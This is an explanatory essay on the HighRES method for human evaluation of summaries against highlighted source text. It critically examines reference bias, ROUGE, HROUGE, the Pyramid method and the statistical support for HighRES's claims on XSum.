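# HighRES: judging summaries against highlighted source text

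## Why evaluate summaries without a reference summary?

Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos (2019) introduced HighRES (Highlight-based Reference-less Evaluation of Summarization), a method for having people judge machine-written summaries. One group of people highlights what matters in the source text, and a second group rates summaries against the highlighted text. The more common practice is to compare summaries with a reference summary written by a person.

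The source document is the text a system has to summarize, and the reference summary is the human-written model answer. Some systems are extractive and copy whole sentences from the source. Others are abstractive and put the content into new wording, which is closer to what people do but much harder to score. Judging a summary's content involves both salience and faithfulness. Salience is how important a piece of the source is, and so how much it deserves a place in the summary. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in the summary. A faithful summary can still be useless if it contains only a detail that no reader needed.

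Hardy and colleagues tried out their method on XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* Each article opens with a one-sentence summary, typically by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues separated that sentence from the article and used it as the reference summary. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23. About 36% of the words in the summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 17% in similar CNN and Daily Mail data, so a system that only copies sentences does badly on XSum.

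HighRES compares two abstractive systems. PTGen, a pointer-generator network from 2017, processes the text as a sequence of words and can produce a word of its own or copy one from the source. TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues published with XSum, is a convolutional network. It processes the text in overlapping windows, stacked in layers so that distant words can influence one another. It also receives numerical descriptions of the topics of the article and of each word in it, which should help it identify the important words.

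### What ROUGE rewards

The standard automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words; a unigram is one word and a bigram is two. ROUGE recall is the fraction of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the system's summary.

Suppose the four-word reference summary is "the queen thanked well-wishers". One system writes "the monarch expressed gratitude", a true paraphrase that shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its unigram recall is 1/4. Another writes "the queen thanked photographers", which is false but scores 3/4. The gap is wider for bigram recall, where the true summary scores 0/3 and the false one 2/3.

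Here the true summary scores lower because of its wording, but it could also score lower because of its choice of content. Hardy and colleagues illustrate HighRES with a BBC article about the Queen thanking people for messages on her 90th birthday. The article also describes three months of celebrations and explains why she has a second, official birthday in June, but the reference mentions only the thanks. A summary about the celebrations might serve many readers just as well, yet it would share almost nothing with the reference.

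Reference bias is the penalty a good summary gets for differing from the single reference it is compared with. Several references would reduce this bias, since a summary would have more chances to match, and a fact that most of the writers included is probably important. With one reference per article, a single writer's choices become the standard. Most large summarization datasets, including XSum, have only one because each additional reference costs money.

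### Are human judges biased too?

Hardy and colleagues think reference bias affects human judges as well as software, even though a person can see that "monarch" and "queen" are the same woman. They rely partly on a study of machine translation, Fomicheva and Specia's *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (2016), in which 20 people graded the same 100 Chinese-to-English machine translations on a five-point scale. The graders were split into four groups, each with a different professional translation as its reference. The average grade ranged from 1.98 to 2.74 across the groups. Graders who shared a reference also agreed with each other slightly more than graders who did not (a kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, of 0.197 against 0.163). Fomicheva and Specia concluded that references strongly bias human judges. However, they had picked the 100 sentences whose machine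 translations varied most in similarity to the different references, which is where a bias would be largest.

Hardy and colleagues do not discuss a reply published a year later. In *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) reran the analysis and found several mistakes in how Fomicheva and Specia had calculated their margins of error. With those corrected, the difference in agreement was no longer significant. The gap in average grades was not good evidence of reference bias either. The four groups differed by 0.76 points, but graders within one group, who all had the same reference, differed by as much as 0.97. Some people grade more harshly than others, and five people per group is too few to average that out.

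Ma and colleagues then ran a better experiment. They hired professional translators to correct each machine translation, changing only what was wrong with it. A grader who compares the output with its own corrected version has little chance to penalize mere differences in wording. If grades against an ordinary reference suffer from reference bias, they should come apart from these cleaner grades. They mostly did not: the two sets correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic score that works much like ROUGE, managed only 0.399 and 0.588. So the software was biased, and Ma and colleagues found no significant evidence that the people were. (The reply has not always travelled well. *REBEAL* (2026), a recent translation study, lists Ma and colleagues among the evidence that references bias annotators.)

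This weakens the case for HighRES, though less than it might seem to. Two good translations of a sentence have the same meaning, so a judge who can look past wording has no reason to prefer the one closer to the reference, but two good summaries of an article can contain different facts. In one odd case from the reply, the English phrase was "a straightforward man". The machine translated it with the Spanish for a simple man, while the reference used the Spanish for a sincere one. Ma and colleagues considered both correct, yet the machine's version got a low grade. They set it aside as a single exception, which is reasonable for translation, but in summarization two acceptable answers normally differ in content.

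### Reading the source instead

Judges can avoid reference bias by comparing each summary with the source document. To avoid the same bias in translation, bilingual annotators in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) graded translations against the Chinese original.

Summarization had no settled practice for human evaluation. Hardy and colleagues surveyed 26 recent papers from the main computational linguistics conferences and found that 11, including the one that introduced PTGen, reported no human evaluation. Of the other 15, five only ranked summaries against one another, seven only scored each summary on its own, and three did both. Rankings are easier to produce, but they depend on which other systems are in the comparison. The 15 papers also differed in what judges saw alongside the summaries. Five used only the source document, two used only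 the reference summary, and five used both in some form. The survey records neither for the remaining three.

The survey lists Narayan's own earlier work among the reference-based methods. In that approach, someone writes questions from the reference summary, and readers try to answer them from the system's summary alone. This tests only the content that the reference writer happened to include. Narayan and colleagues had used this method as part of their argument that TConvS2S was the better system.

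Judges can read a one-sentence reference in seconds, but the result will favour summaries that made the same choices as the reference. Reading the whole article is fairer but takes far more effort and, according to Hardy and colleagues, is known to produce low agreement between judges. They cite a 2004 paper, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, which only loosely supports that last claim. Nenkova and Passonneau write that stable human judgments of summaries are hard to get, but the figure they cite, that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts only 82% of the time, comes from a task in which people compared a summary with a human-written one, not with the source.

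Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) offer a different diagnosis in *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*. They blame the question that evaluators have to answer. Giving a summary one overall grade is more subjective than making many small decisions about whether a particular fact is present.

### The Pyramid method and its price

The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in their 2004 paper, is based on small decisions of that kind. Several people first summarize the same material. Trained annotators then mark content units in these human summaries. Each unit is a single fact no longer than a clause, and different wordings of the same fact count as one unit. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. In the paper's example, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, so that unit has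 weight 4. Three gave the date of the indictment, so the date has weight 3.

To score a system's summary, an annotator finds the units in it and adds up their weights. The Pyramid score is this total divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could have reached:

P = (1·D₁ + 2·D₂ + … + n·Dₙ) / Max

Here n is the number of human summaries and Dᵢ is the number of units of weight i in the system's summary. If the pyramid has two units of weight 4, four of weight 3, and lighter ones below, the best possible four-unit summary totals 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one unit of weight 4, one of weight 3 and two of weight 1 totals 9, so it scores 9/14, or about 0.64. Six combinations of four units total 14, so equally good summaries can differ in content.

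Nenkova and Passonneau also measured the errors that come from using too few human summaries, testing on summaries directly, as the translation studies could not. They treated scores from pyramids of nine human summaries as correct and checked how often using smaller pyramids changed the judgment of which summary in a pair was better, or whether they were equal. With a single human summary, the judgment was wrong 35% of the time, and 8% of the pairs that clearly differed in quality were ranked in reverse order. With four human summaries the reversals disappeared, and with five the total error fell to 10%. Because the annotators matched meanings, these errors came from one writer's choice of facts rather than from wording. The data were small (three sets of news articles, with 100-word summaries all written by people), but the results fit the argument about content.

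The pyramid method requires four or five human summaries per source, which is a lot of work, and Nenkova and Passonneau themselves call building a pyramid "laborious". Someone must also check every new system summary against the pyramid by hand. Shapira and colleagues note that only a few official benchmarks ever used the method.

In their own version, crowd workers extract short factual statements from each reference, and other workers check a sample of 32 statements per topic against each system summary. On the 2006 benchmark data, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74 with expert Pyramid scores, compared with 0.60 for overall grades from experts. Evaluating one system on 20 topics cost $108, but the method still relied on four reference summaries per topic. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) applied the same procedure to a news dataset with one reference per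 article. With only one reference, repetition can't show which facts are more important, and a single writer again decides what counts.

Highlighting is one way to gather many people's views of what is salient without asking any of them to write a summary.

### The critique since 2019

Reference-based scoring is still common. In *References Matter* (2025), a team from LMU Munich and Utrecht University surveyed summarization papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found ROUGE in 79% of them. They also tested how much the ranking of systems depends on the choice of reference. Their largest comparison used the outputs of 20 systems on 100 news articles, each with eleven human references. They drew one reference per article at random, ranked the systems by ROUGE, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orderings are identical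 and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau for unigram ROUGE was 0.51, and some pairs of rankings had a slightly negative tau. Two laboratories could therefore easily find different systems to be the best on the same articles if they used different references.

The instability nearly disappeared on a set of summaries at most 75 characters long, where the average was 0.99, though there were only four systems to rank. On one-sentence summaries from twelve genres, which are closer in form to XSum, the average was again about 0.5.

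One option is to keep the references and replace ROUGE. The team recommends roughly this for datasets with a single reference. BLEURT, a score from a language model trained on human ratings, gave much steadier rankings (0.86 on the news articles), but steady rankings can still be wrong. With one reference, BLEURT typically matched human ratings of individual summaries less well than ROUGE did, and it matched them better only as references were added.

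A newer worry is that human references may no longer be better than model summaries. In the Munich and Utrecht team's study, three master's students typically scored language models' summaries slightly higher than human ones. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a much larger study of 1,820 samples from five datasets, ranging from Chinese web novels to EU law. For each sample, three crowd workers saw the source document beside six unlabelled summaries, one written by a human and five by models that were current in spring 2026. The human summary ranked above any given model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases. Human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness but trailed those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence.

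Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier studies favoured machine summaries because their judges gave one overall preference, which let fluent prose hide a lack of content. That cannot explain the Munich and Utrecht result, because those students also scored each quality separately. The two studies used different texts, models and judges, and their disagreement is unresolved. Either result is a problem for reference-based scoring. If the machine's summary is better, resemblance to the reference is the wrong target, and if the human's is better, it is still only one of several good summaries.

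Liu and colleagues' study also bears on the claim that judges who read the source cannot agree. Its judges saw the source and rated the reference as just another candidate summary. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was at least 0.70 on every quality in every dataset. However, only 167 of 787 people passed a qualification test that compared their ratings with experts' ratings, and Liu and colleagues later dropped annotators whose scores differed too much from everyone else's, which raises agreement by itself.

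## How does HighRES work?

Hardy and colleagues split the evaluation into three jobs: highlighting an article, rating a summary's content against the highlights, and rating only the summary's language. They hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for all three and sampled 50 articles from XSum's test set.

### Highlighting the article

A highlighter reads one BBC article, without seeing a summary, and marks the words or phrases that matter. Each highlight can be any length, but the total cannot exceed K words. Hardy and colleagues set K at 30, slightly more than the length of a typical XSum reference summary. They suggested using the journalist's checklist of who, what, when, where, why and how, but did not require it. Ten people highlighted each article, producing 500 sets of highlights.

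The 30-word limit makes each worker decide what to keep, as a summary writer does, but without having to compose a sentence. If there were no limit, a cautious worker could mark half the article and reveal almost nothing about what is important in it. Ten workers' selections take the place of ten reference summaries, and the number of people who marked a passage plays the same role as the weight of a content unit in the Pyramid method.

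The match is loose, however, because a highlight marks a passage rather than a fact. If an article states a fact twice, some highlighters may mark one passage and some the other, and the fact will then look less important than they all thought it was.

Because the highlighters never see a summary, other researchers can reuse their highlights to evaluate later systems. Xu, Dušek and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-based Content Weighting for Evaluating Abstractive Summarisation*, used the published HighRES code to score a newer system, BERTSumAbs, on the same 50 articles. They also adapted the highlighting interface to show workers the article and its reference summary, with one fact in the summary in bold. The workers marked the passages in the article that supported that fact. These highlights depend on what the reference's writer chose to include, so a different reference would need new highlights.

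Only the highlighting is reusable. As with the Pyramid method, people still have to judge every new summary.

To catch careless work, Hardy and colleagues ended each highlighting job with a true/false question about the article and threw out the highlights of anyone who got it wrong. This filter is weak, since a worker who hasn't read the article will guess correctly half the time.

### Rating the content

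Content judges see the article with all ten people's highlights merged into a heat map. The more people marked a word, the darker its colour. Next to the article is the summary, which judges rate on two statements by moving sliders that run from 1 to 100:

- "All important information is present in the summary" (recall)
- "Only important information is in the summary" (precision)

A summary of the article about the Queen's birthday that mentions only her thanks might get a high precision rating, because the thanks are important, but a lower recall rating, because it leaves out three months of celebrations. Three people rate each summary, and each must also answer a true/false question correctly.

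The heat map shows judges which parts of the article the highlighters considered important. Judges given a plain article have to decide what is important themselves before checking whether the summary contains it, and two judges may differ at either step. HighRES judges still have to reduce the comparison to one overall number for precision and one for recall, though, and Shapira and colleagues blamed overall grades for disagreement between evaluators.

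Judges still decide, in part, which content in the article is important. Ten people who can each highlight 30 words may highlight up to 300 in total, about 70% of an average XSum article, so judges have a slider that removes the highlighting from passages few people marked. Two judges who set the slider differently will rate the same summary against different ideas of what is important.

HighRES raters give summaries absolute scores instead of ranking them, so a laboratory can evaluate one system today and another next year without repeating the first evaluation. However, some people grade more harshly than others, as Ma and colleagues found in translation, and this affects absolute scores but not rankings. Hardy and colleagues note that researchers often use relative methods to improve agreement among raters, but they support absolute scores by citing translation research in which such scores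 correlated highly with rankings.

Hardy's doctoral thesis, *Guiding Abstractive Summarization using Structural Information* (2021), which also presents HighRES, describes an earlier compromise by the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a series of evaluation campaigns for summarization systems. From 2002, DUC gave each judge access to all the summaries of a document so that the judge's scores would at least be consistent with one another.

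### Rating the language

Language judges see the summary without the article. They rate its fluency and clarity, again from 1 to 100. A fluent summary sounds natural and has no grammatical problems. In a clear summary, the reader can easily tell which person, place or event each noun phrase refers to and what each sentence means.

The idea of clarity comes from DUC. In 2003 its judges estimated how many nouns in a summary had no identifiable referent. By 2005 they were grading "referential clarity" on a five-point scale, separately from grammar. Later researchers mostly stopped separating the two. Of the 15 papers with human evaluation in Hardy and colleagues' survey, eight rated fluency and none rated clarity. HighRES brings clarity back and broadens it to include whether the sentence as a whole makes sense, while DUC's 2005 definition covered only what words refer to.

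One of TConvS2S's summaries shows why the broader form is useful: "dick advocaat has resigned as sunderland manager until the end of the season". Its grammar is fine, and it is obvious who Dick Advocaat is. But nobody can resign until a date, so a reader can't tell what happened. Judges gave the summary 93 for fluency but 44 for clarity.

Hardy and colleagues worried that a judge who had just noticed bad grammar would mark down clarity too, so they put the two ratings on separate screens. They also included three summaries of known quality in each job. The good one was unedited. They made the mediocre and bad ones from sentences picked at random from the article, then added some grammatical errors to the mediocre one and scrambled the words of the bad one further. They kept a judge's ratings only if the judge ranked these three summaries in the right order.

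Someone who moves the sliders at random will get that order right about one time in six, so this is a stricter test than the true/false question. But it mainly tests fluency. All the deliberate errors are in grammar and word order, and none of the three summaries is grammatical but unclear, as the Advocaat summary is, so a judge who thought clarity meant the same thing as fluency would still pass.

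Even so, these are more checks than most researchers report. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers in which people evaluated machine-written text. Only 6% described any filtering of bad data, such as attention checks, and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgments. About half provided the guidelines the judges worked from.

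### The missing question

HighRES judges assess whether a summary contains all the important information, whether it contains only important information, whether it is fluent, and whether it is clear. They are not asked whether the source document supports the summary.

The precision question comes closest to catching invented information. Suppose a summary of the birthday article says that the Queen thanked photographers, whom the article never mentions. One judge may give a low score because invented information can't be important. Another may give a high score because whom the Queen thanked is important and the summary covers nothing else. The wording of the question allows both readings. Language judges can't catch such errors because they don't see the article. The reference summary for the Sunderland article, which Xu and colleagues reprint, says that Advocaat resigned, but PTGen's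 summary says that the club appointed him. Language judges found PTGen's summary clumsy and very unclear, but they couldn't have known that it was false.

Hardy and colleagues knew about this criterion. Their survey has a column for "correctness", which three of the earlier papers had rated, but they left it blank for HighRES. They compare rating correctness to fact-checking and call it "a challenging task in its own right". They also say HighRES improves on evaluations that rate only correctness or fluency, because it takes salience into account. That is a good reason to add salience, but it doesn't justify leaving out correctness. Two years later, Hardy listed correctness among the common criteria for a good summary and warned that neural systems often get numbers, dates and facts wrong, but the HighRES questions in the thesis are the same.

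HighRES could have asked whether the article supports the summary without needing a different kind of protocol. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of human ratings for 96,000 summaries in six languages, some of them of XSum articles, has a very similar design. Raters answer questions about language before they see the article and questions about content afterwards, and they never see the reference as a standard of comparison. One content question asks whether all the information in the summary is attributable to the article. In their guidelines, Liu and colleagues likewise tell judges to verify a summary's claims against the source document first.

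### HROUGE

A program can also use the highlights. HROUGE, a variant of ROUGE, compares a summary with the source document instead of a reference summary, and gives more weight to words that more people highlighted.

Each word in the document first gets a count of the people who highlighted it, with a correction for short highlights. Someone who marked 15 words out of a possible 30 counts as half a person. If Hₖ is the text that person k highlighted and len(Hₖ) is its length in words, then for a word w

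NumH(w) = Σ len(Hₖ) / K, summed over every person k who highlighted w

Dividing by N, the number of highlighters, gives a weight between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if everyone marked the word and everyone used the full allowance. The weight of an n-gram g is the average weight of its n words. If g occurs c times in the document, HROUGE also averages over the occurrences:

β(g) = (1/c) · Σ [ (1/n) · Σ NumH(w)/N ]

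The inner sum runs over the n words of one occurrence, and the outer sum over all c occurrences.

Both adjustments have side effects. A person who marks 15 words instead of 30 contributes a quarter as much in total, because they mark half as many words and each has half the weight. People who thought little in the article mattered therefore have less influence. Averaging over occurrences can lower the weight of main characters' names. If an article names a person ten times and people highlight only the first mention, the name gets a tenth of the weight it would get if it appeared once.

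For a document D and a summary S, the scores are

Recall = Σ β(g) · count(g, D∩S) / Σ β(g) · count(g, D)

Precision = Σ β(g) · count(g, D∩S) / Σ count(g, S)

Recall and precision have the same numerator, which is the total weight of the n-grams that the summary shares with the document. In it, count(g, D∩S) is the number of occurrences the two texts share. Recall divides this total by the weight of all the n-grams in the document, which gives the share of the highlighted material that the summary contains. Precision divides it by the number of n-grams in the summary, which gives their average weight, counting any that are absent from the document as zero.

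Suppose the whole document is "the queen thanked well-wishers on social media", and two annotators may each highlight up to four words (N = 2, K = 4). Annotator 1 highlights "queen thanked well-wishers", which is three words, so each word counts 3/4. Annotator 2 highlights "queen thanked" and "social media", which is four words, so each word counts 1.

| Word | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Weight |
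|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| queen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| thanked | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |
| well-wishers | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| social | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| media | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The weights add up to 3.125. The true summary "the queen thanked fans" picks up 0.875 + 0.875 = 1.75, which gives it a unigram precision of 1.75/4, or 0.44, and a recall of 1.75/3.125, or 0.56. The false summary "the queen thanked media" also picks up the 0.5 for "media", so it scores higher on both, with 0.56 and 0.72, because HROUGE rewards important words regardless of what the summary says with them. The false summary also beats "the queen thanked well-wishers", which is copied from the document and scores 0.53 and 0.68, because "media" has more weight than "well-wishers".

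Using bigrams removes the false summary's advantage over "the queen thanked fans", because the pair "thanked media" does not occur in the document. But the two summaries then tie, at 0.44 for precision and 0.46 for recall.

The example also shows why Hardy and colleagues left the denominator of precision unweighted. If they had weighted it, "fans" would add nothing to the denominator, and both "the queen thanked fans" and "the queen thanked fans in Antarctica" would score 1.75/1.75, a perfect 1. A system could then add any amount of irrelevant or invented material without losing precision, as long as it used words that nobody had highlighted.

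Hardy and colleagues concede that HROUGE penalizes summaries that do not reuse the document's words, much as ROUGE penalizes those that do not reuse the reference's words. They argue that the highlights at least reflect the views of several people, whereas ROUGE usually has one reference. This helps HROUGE judge a summary's content, but it still penalizes different wording. The earlier paraphrase, "the monarch expressed gratitude", gets an HROUGE score of zero because the only word it shares with the document is "the", which nobody highlighted. The problem is especially serious on XSum, where even the journalists' own summaries use many words that are not in the article, and each of those words lowers the precision score.

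## What did the HighRES experiment show?

Hardy and colleagues had crowd workers rate three one-sentence summaries of each of the 50 XSum articles: PTGen's, TConvS2S's and the journalist's own, which served as the reference. The workers judged summaries against the article with its heat map, the plain article, or the reference summary alone. Three people rated each summary in each of these conditions, except that nobody rated the reference summary against itself.

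HighRES draws two main conclusions from these ratings: highlights make judges agree more, and highlights reveal differences between systems that other methods miss. The published figures support neither conclusion very well. The second also favors TConvS2S, which Narayan co-created along with XSum.

### How far do highlighters agree?

Before anyone rates a summary, ten people have to produce a heat map, and they turn out to disagree a lot. Hardy and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

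κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is how often two highlighters give a word the same label, marked or unmarked, and C is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 when everyone marks the same words and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. It averaged 0.19 over the 50 articles and ranged from 0.04 to 0.32.

The correction for chance matters because people leave most words unmarked. Someone who uses the full 30 words on an article of average length marks 7% of it, so two people marking at random would give the same label to 87% of the words. A kappa of 0.19 raises that only to about 90%. At that kappa, if one person marks a word, a second person has roughly a 25% chance of marking it too, compared with 7% at random. The ten sets of highlights together covered 38% of an article on average. Ten identical sets would have covered about 7%, and ten random ones about half.

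Hardy and colleagues argue that the disagreement among highlighters reflects honest differences of opinion, not bad work. In the article with the highest agreement, the highlights cluster in a few places and the reference summary gives the news itself. In the article with the lowest, the highlights are scattered throughout and the reference summary gives only the topic. Their explanation is that some articles have a more obvious main point than others. This is plausible, but it rests on two articles, and careless workers who got past the true/false question would also scatter their highlights.

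Better evidence for their reading comes from *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), in which Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had relied on. Whole sentences are much easier to agree on than single words. Even so, of the 16.6 sentences in an average article, at least one person chose 5.4, three or more people agreed on only 0.6, and all five agreed on 0.03, or about three sentences in the entire set. When other workers were given three questions per article that their summary had to answer, the number of sentences that three or more people chose rose to 1.4, and the number that all five chose rose to 0.25.

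People therefore disagree partly because nobody has told them what the summary is for. HighRES only suggested the journalist's questions as a guide, and firmer instructions would probably have raised kappa. But then whoever writes the instructions decides what is important, much as the writer of a reference summary does.

A different ten people might have produced a different heat map, which would have given judges a different standard to rate against. Averaging ten people's highlights reduces this risk. If kappa is treated as the correlation between two individual highlighters, the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates how reliable an average is, predicts the correlation between two separate panels of ten. The prediction is about 0.70 for a typical article, 0.82 for the best and 0.29 for the worst. So the heat maps are probably fairly stable on most articles and close to arbitrary on a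 few. Hardy and colleagues don't report testing this with a second panel.

### The content scores

These are the average ratings, from 1 to 100:

| What judges saw and rated | TConvS2S | PTGen | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights: precision | 57.42 | 50.94 | 67.90 |
| Highlights: recall | 49.95 | 44.41 | 56.83 |
| Plain article: precision | 52.55 | 48.57 | 66.01 |
| Plain article: recall | 41.04 | 39.21 | 52.45 |
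| Reference: precision | 46.75 | 44.24 | – |
| Reference: recall | 36.45 | 38.24 | – |

Judges who saw the article ranked the journalist's summaries first, TConvS2S's second and PTGen's third, with or without highlights. Highlights widened TConvS2S's lead over PTGen from 3.98 to 6.48 points on precision and from 1.83 to 5.54 on recall. When judges compared the summaries with the reference summary instead of the article, TConvS2S led PTGen by 2.51 points on precision but trailed by 1.79 on recall.

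Hardy and colleagues present the wider gap between TConvS2S and PTGen as a strength of HighRES, but they don't mention that the journalist's lead over both systems narrowed. The lead over TConvS2S fell from 13.46 points to 10.48 on precision and from 11.41 to 6.88 on recall, and the lead over PTGen fell slightly on both. Highlights raised every score in the table, but they raised TConvS2S's the most, which moved it further ahead of PTGen and closer to the journalist.

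### Did highlights make judges agree?

To measure agreement, Hardy and colleagues used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by their mean. They added a small correction for having only three judges:

cv = (1 + 1/4n) · σ / x̄

Here σ is the standard deviation, x̄ is the mean and n is 3. A lower value is supposed to mean closer agreement. With highlights, the value was lower in four of six comparisons, equal in one and higher in one.

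The coefficient of variation depends on how high the scores are, because it divides by the mean. Two judges who give a summary 20 and 40 differ by 20 points, as do two who give 60 and 80, but without the correction the first pair has a coefficient of 0.47 and the second 0.20. Highlights raised every average score, so the coefficient could have fallen even if the judges agreed no more closely than before.

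The two right-hand columns below give approximate standard deviations, which do not appear in the paper. They come from multiplying the coefficients by the means and removing the correction.

| Ratings | cv, highlights | cv, plain article | Std. deviation, highlights | Std. deviation, plain article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TConvS2S precision | 0.67 | 0.75 | 35.5 | 36.4 |
| TConvS2S recall | 0.80 | 0.83 | 36.9 | 31.4 |
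| PTGen precision | 0.73 | 0.73 | 34.3 | 32.7 |
| PTGen recall | 0.86 | 0.90 | 35.3 | 32.6 |
| Journalist precision | 0.49 | 0.48 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
| Journalist recall | 0.63 | 0.67 | 33.0 | 32.4 |

The spread of the ratings went up with highlights in five of the six comparisons. The result also depends on the choice of scale. If judges had rated how much important information was missing, giving the same answers on a reversed scale, the coefficient of variation for TConvS2S's recall would have been about 0.78 with highlights and 0.57 without, and highlights would have looked harmful.

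The calculation doesn't prove that the highlights were harmful. It assumes that Hardy and colleagues pooled all the ratings of a system, which their description leaves unclear. If they did, the standard deviation mixes disagreement between judges with real differences between summaries, so the coefficient doesn't measure agreement. Judges who could see more clearly which summaries were good would also spread their scores more widely. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the ratings in each condition, would be a much better test, and Hardy and colleagues have released their data.

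HighRES also reports that judges agreed with each other more when they used highlights than when they used the reference summary. It gives no agreement coefficients for the reference condition, so readers can't check this from the paper.

### Is the wider gap real?

Hardy and colleagues report no significance test, so the gap between the two systems could be partly luck. The standard deviations above allow a rough estimate, which again is not from the paper. Each system has 150 ratings per question (50 articles times three judges) with a standard deviation of about 35, so the standard error of the difference between the two systems' averages is about 4 points. TConvS2S's 6.48-point lead on precision is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and its lead on recall is about 1.3. Both are below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

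The claim about highlights also requires the gap to be larger with highlights than without them. The gap was larger by 2.50 points on precision and 3.71 on recall, but the standard errors of these increases are between 5 and 6 points, so chance could easily produce increases of this size.

These figures treat the 150 ratings as independent, but they aren't. Both systems summarized the same articles, so comparing the systems article by article would remove some noise and might make the lead significant. But a person who rates many summaries brings the same habits and preferences to all of them. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) simulated studies of 100 articles in which no system was really better than another. When three people did all the rating, standard tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, they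 still did so about 8% of the time. Hardy and colleagues don't say how many judges took part in total.

Fifty articles is also a small sample. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) estimated that a study of 50 to 100 articles has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two systems only if they are more than 5 points apart on unigram ROUGE recall. TConvS2S and PTGen are about 2 points apart on a similar ROUGE score, although the 5-point estimate is based on CNN and Daily Mail articles and a different way of rating content.

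Agreement between individual judges may matter less than Hardy and colleagues assume. In an experiment on how coherent summaries are, Steen and Markert found that judges agreed little, with an alpha of only 0.22. But when they split the ratings into two halves with different judges and different articles, the systems' average scores in the two halves correlated at 0.96. To compare systems, they recommend rating more summaries once each rather than rating the same summaries several times. This is harder with HighRES, because every additional article needs ten people to highlight it.

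It is also doubtful that other methods would have missed the difference between these two systems, because Narayan and colleagues had already found it twice in 2018, on 50 XSum articles. In one test, people saw the plain article with two summaries and picked the better one. Each system's score was the share of times people chose it as best minus the share of times they chose it as worst. TConvS2S scored 0.037 and PTGen scored −0.218. In the other test, readers answered questions based on the reference summary, and got 46% right from TConvS2S's summaries and 21% from PTGen's. Both differences were significant at the 1% level, though Steen and Markert consider the significance test too lenient. The reference-based question-answering test had therefore separated the systems more sharply than HighRES did.

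The first of those tests asked about fluency as well as content, which may explain some of the difference.

### Fluency and clarity

PTGen is certainly the clumsier writer. Language judges gave these average ratings:

| Summary | Fluency | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| TConvS2S | 69.51 | 67.19 |
| PTGen | 55.24 | 52.49 |
| Journalist | 77.03 | 75.83 |

The two systems are more than 14 points apart on both qualities, over twice as far as on content.

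Fluency and clarity ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Hardy and colleagues call this weak and take it as confirmation that fluency and clarity are different things, though most people would call it fairly strong. Ratings this noisy would not correlate perfectly even if both questions meant the same thing to everyone, so 0.68 should be compared with the correlation between two separate sets of fluency ratings, which they don't report. Summaries like the one about Dick Advocaat's resignation show that a sentence can be fluent and still unclear, but asking about clarity separately gave no new information about which system was better.

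### HROUGE disagrees with the judges

The automatic score built from the same highlights gives different results. The last three columns of this table come from Xu and colleagues' rerun, which includes the newer system BERTSumAbs. All scores are percentages.

| HROUGE score | TConvS2S | PTGen | Journalist | TConvS2S, rerun | PTGen, rerun | BERTSumAbs, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram precision | 7.94 | 7.90 | 7.31 | 7.64 | 7.62 | 8.24 |
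| Unigram recall | 5.42 | 6.46 | 5.73 | 5.37 | 6.42 | 6.25 |
| Bigram precision | 3.30 | 3.37 | 2.39 | 3.16 | 3.25 | 3.29 |
| Bigram recall | 2.11 | 2.64 | 1.84 | 2.08 | 2.61 | 2.41 |

In the original run, PTGen has the highest unigram recall and TConvS2S the lowest. On both bigram precision and bigram recall, PTGen ranks first, TConvS2S second and the journalist last, the reverse of the human ranking. Hardy and colleagues expected something like this because HROUGE rewards copying and PTGen can copy.

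HighRES takes PTGen's high HROUGE score as evidence that it copies the important parts of the article. If PTGen were especially good at picking out important words, its lead should be larger under HROUGE than under ordinary ROUGE, which was also calculated against the article but gives every word the same weight. Its lead over TConvS2S on unigram recall is 19% under both, and its lead on bigram recall falls from 36% under ROUGE to 25% under HROUGE. All three kinds of summary favour highlighted words to about the same degree. PTGen's summaries are also about 12% longer than TConvS2S's across XSum, which helps recall. The 500 sets of highlights did not change the order of the three on any of the four automatic measures.

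Xu and colleagues wanted a score that would count the same content as a match even when the wording differed. Their program breaks the article and a summary into facts, each recording roughly who did what to whom. It then uses a language model to weight each fact in the article by its similarity to the facts in the summary. The program does this once with the reference summary and once with a system's summary, and the system's score is the correlation between the two sets of weights. A system scores well if its summary draws on the same parts of the article as the journalist's.

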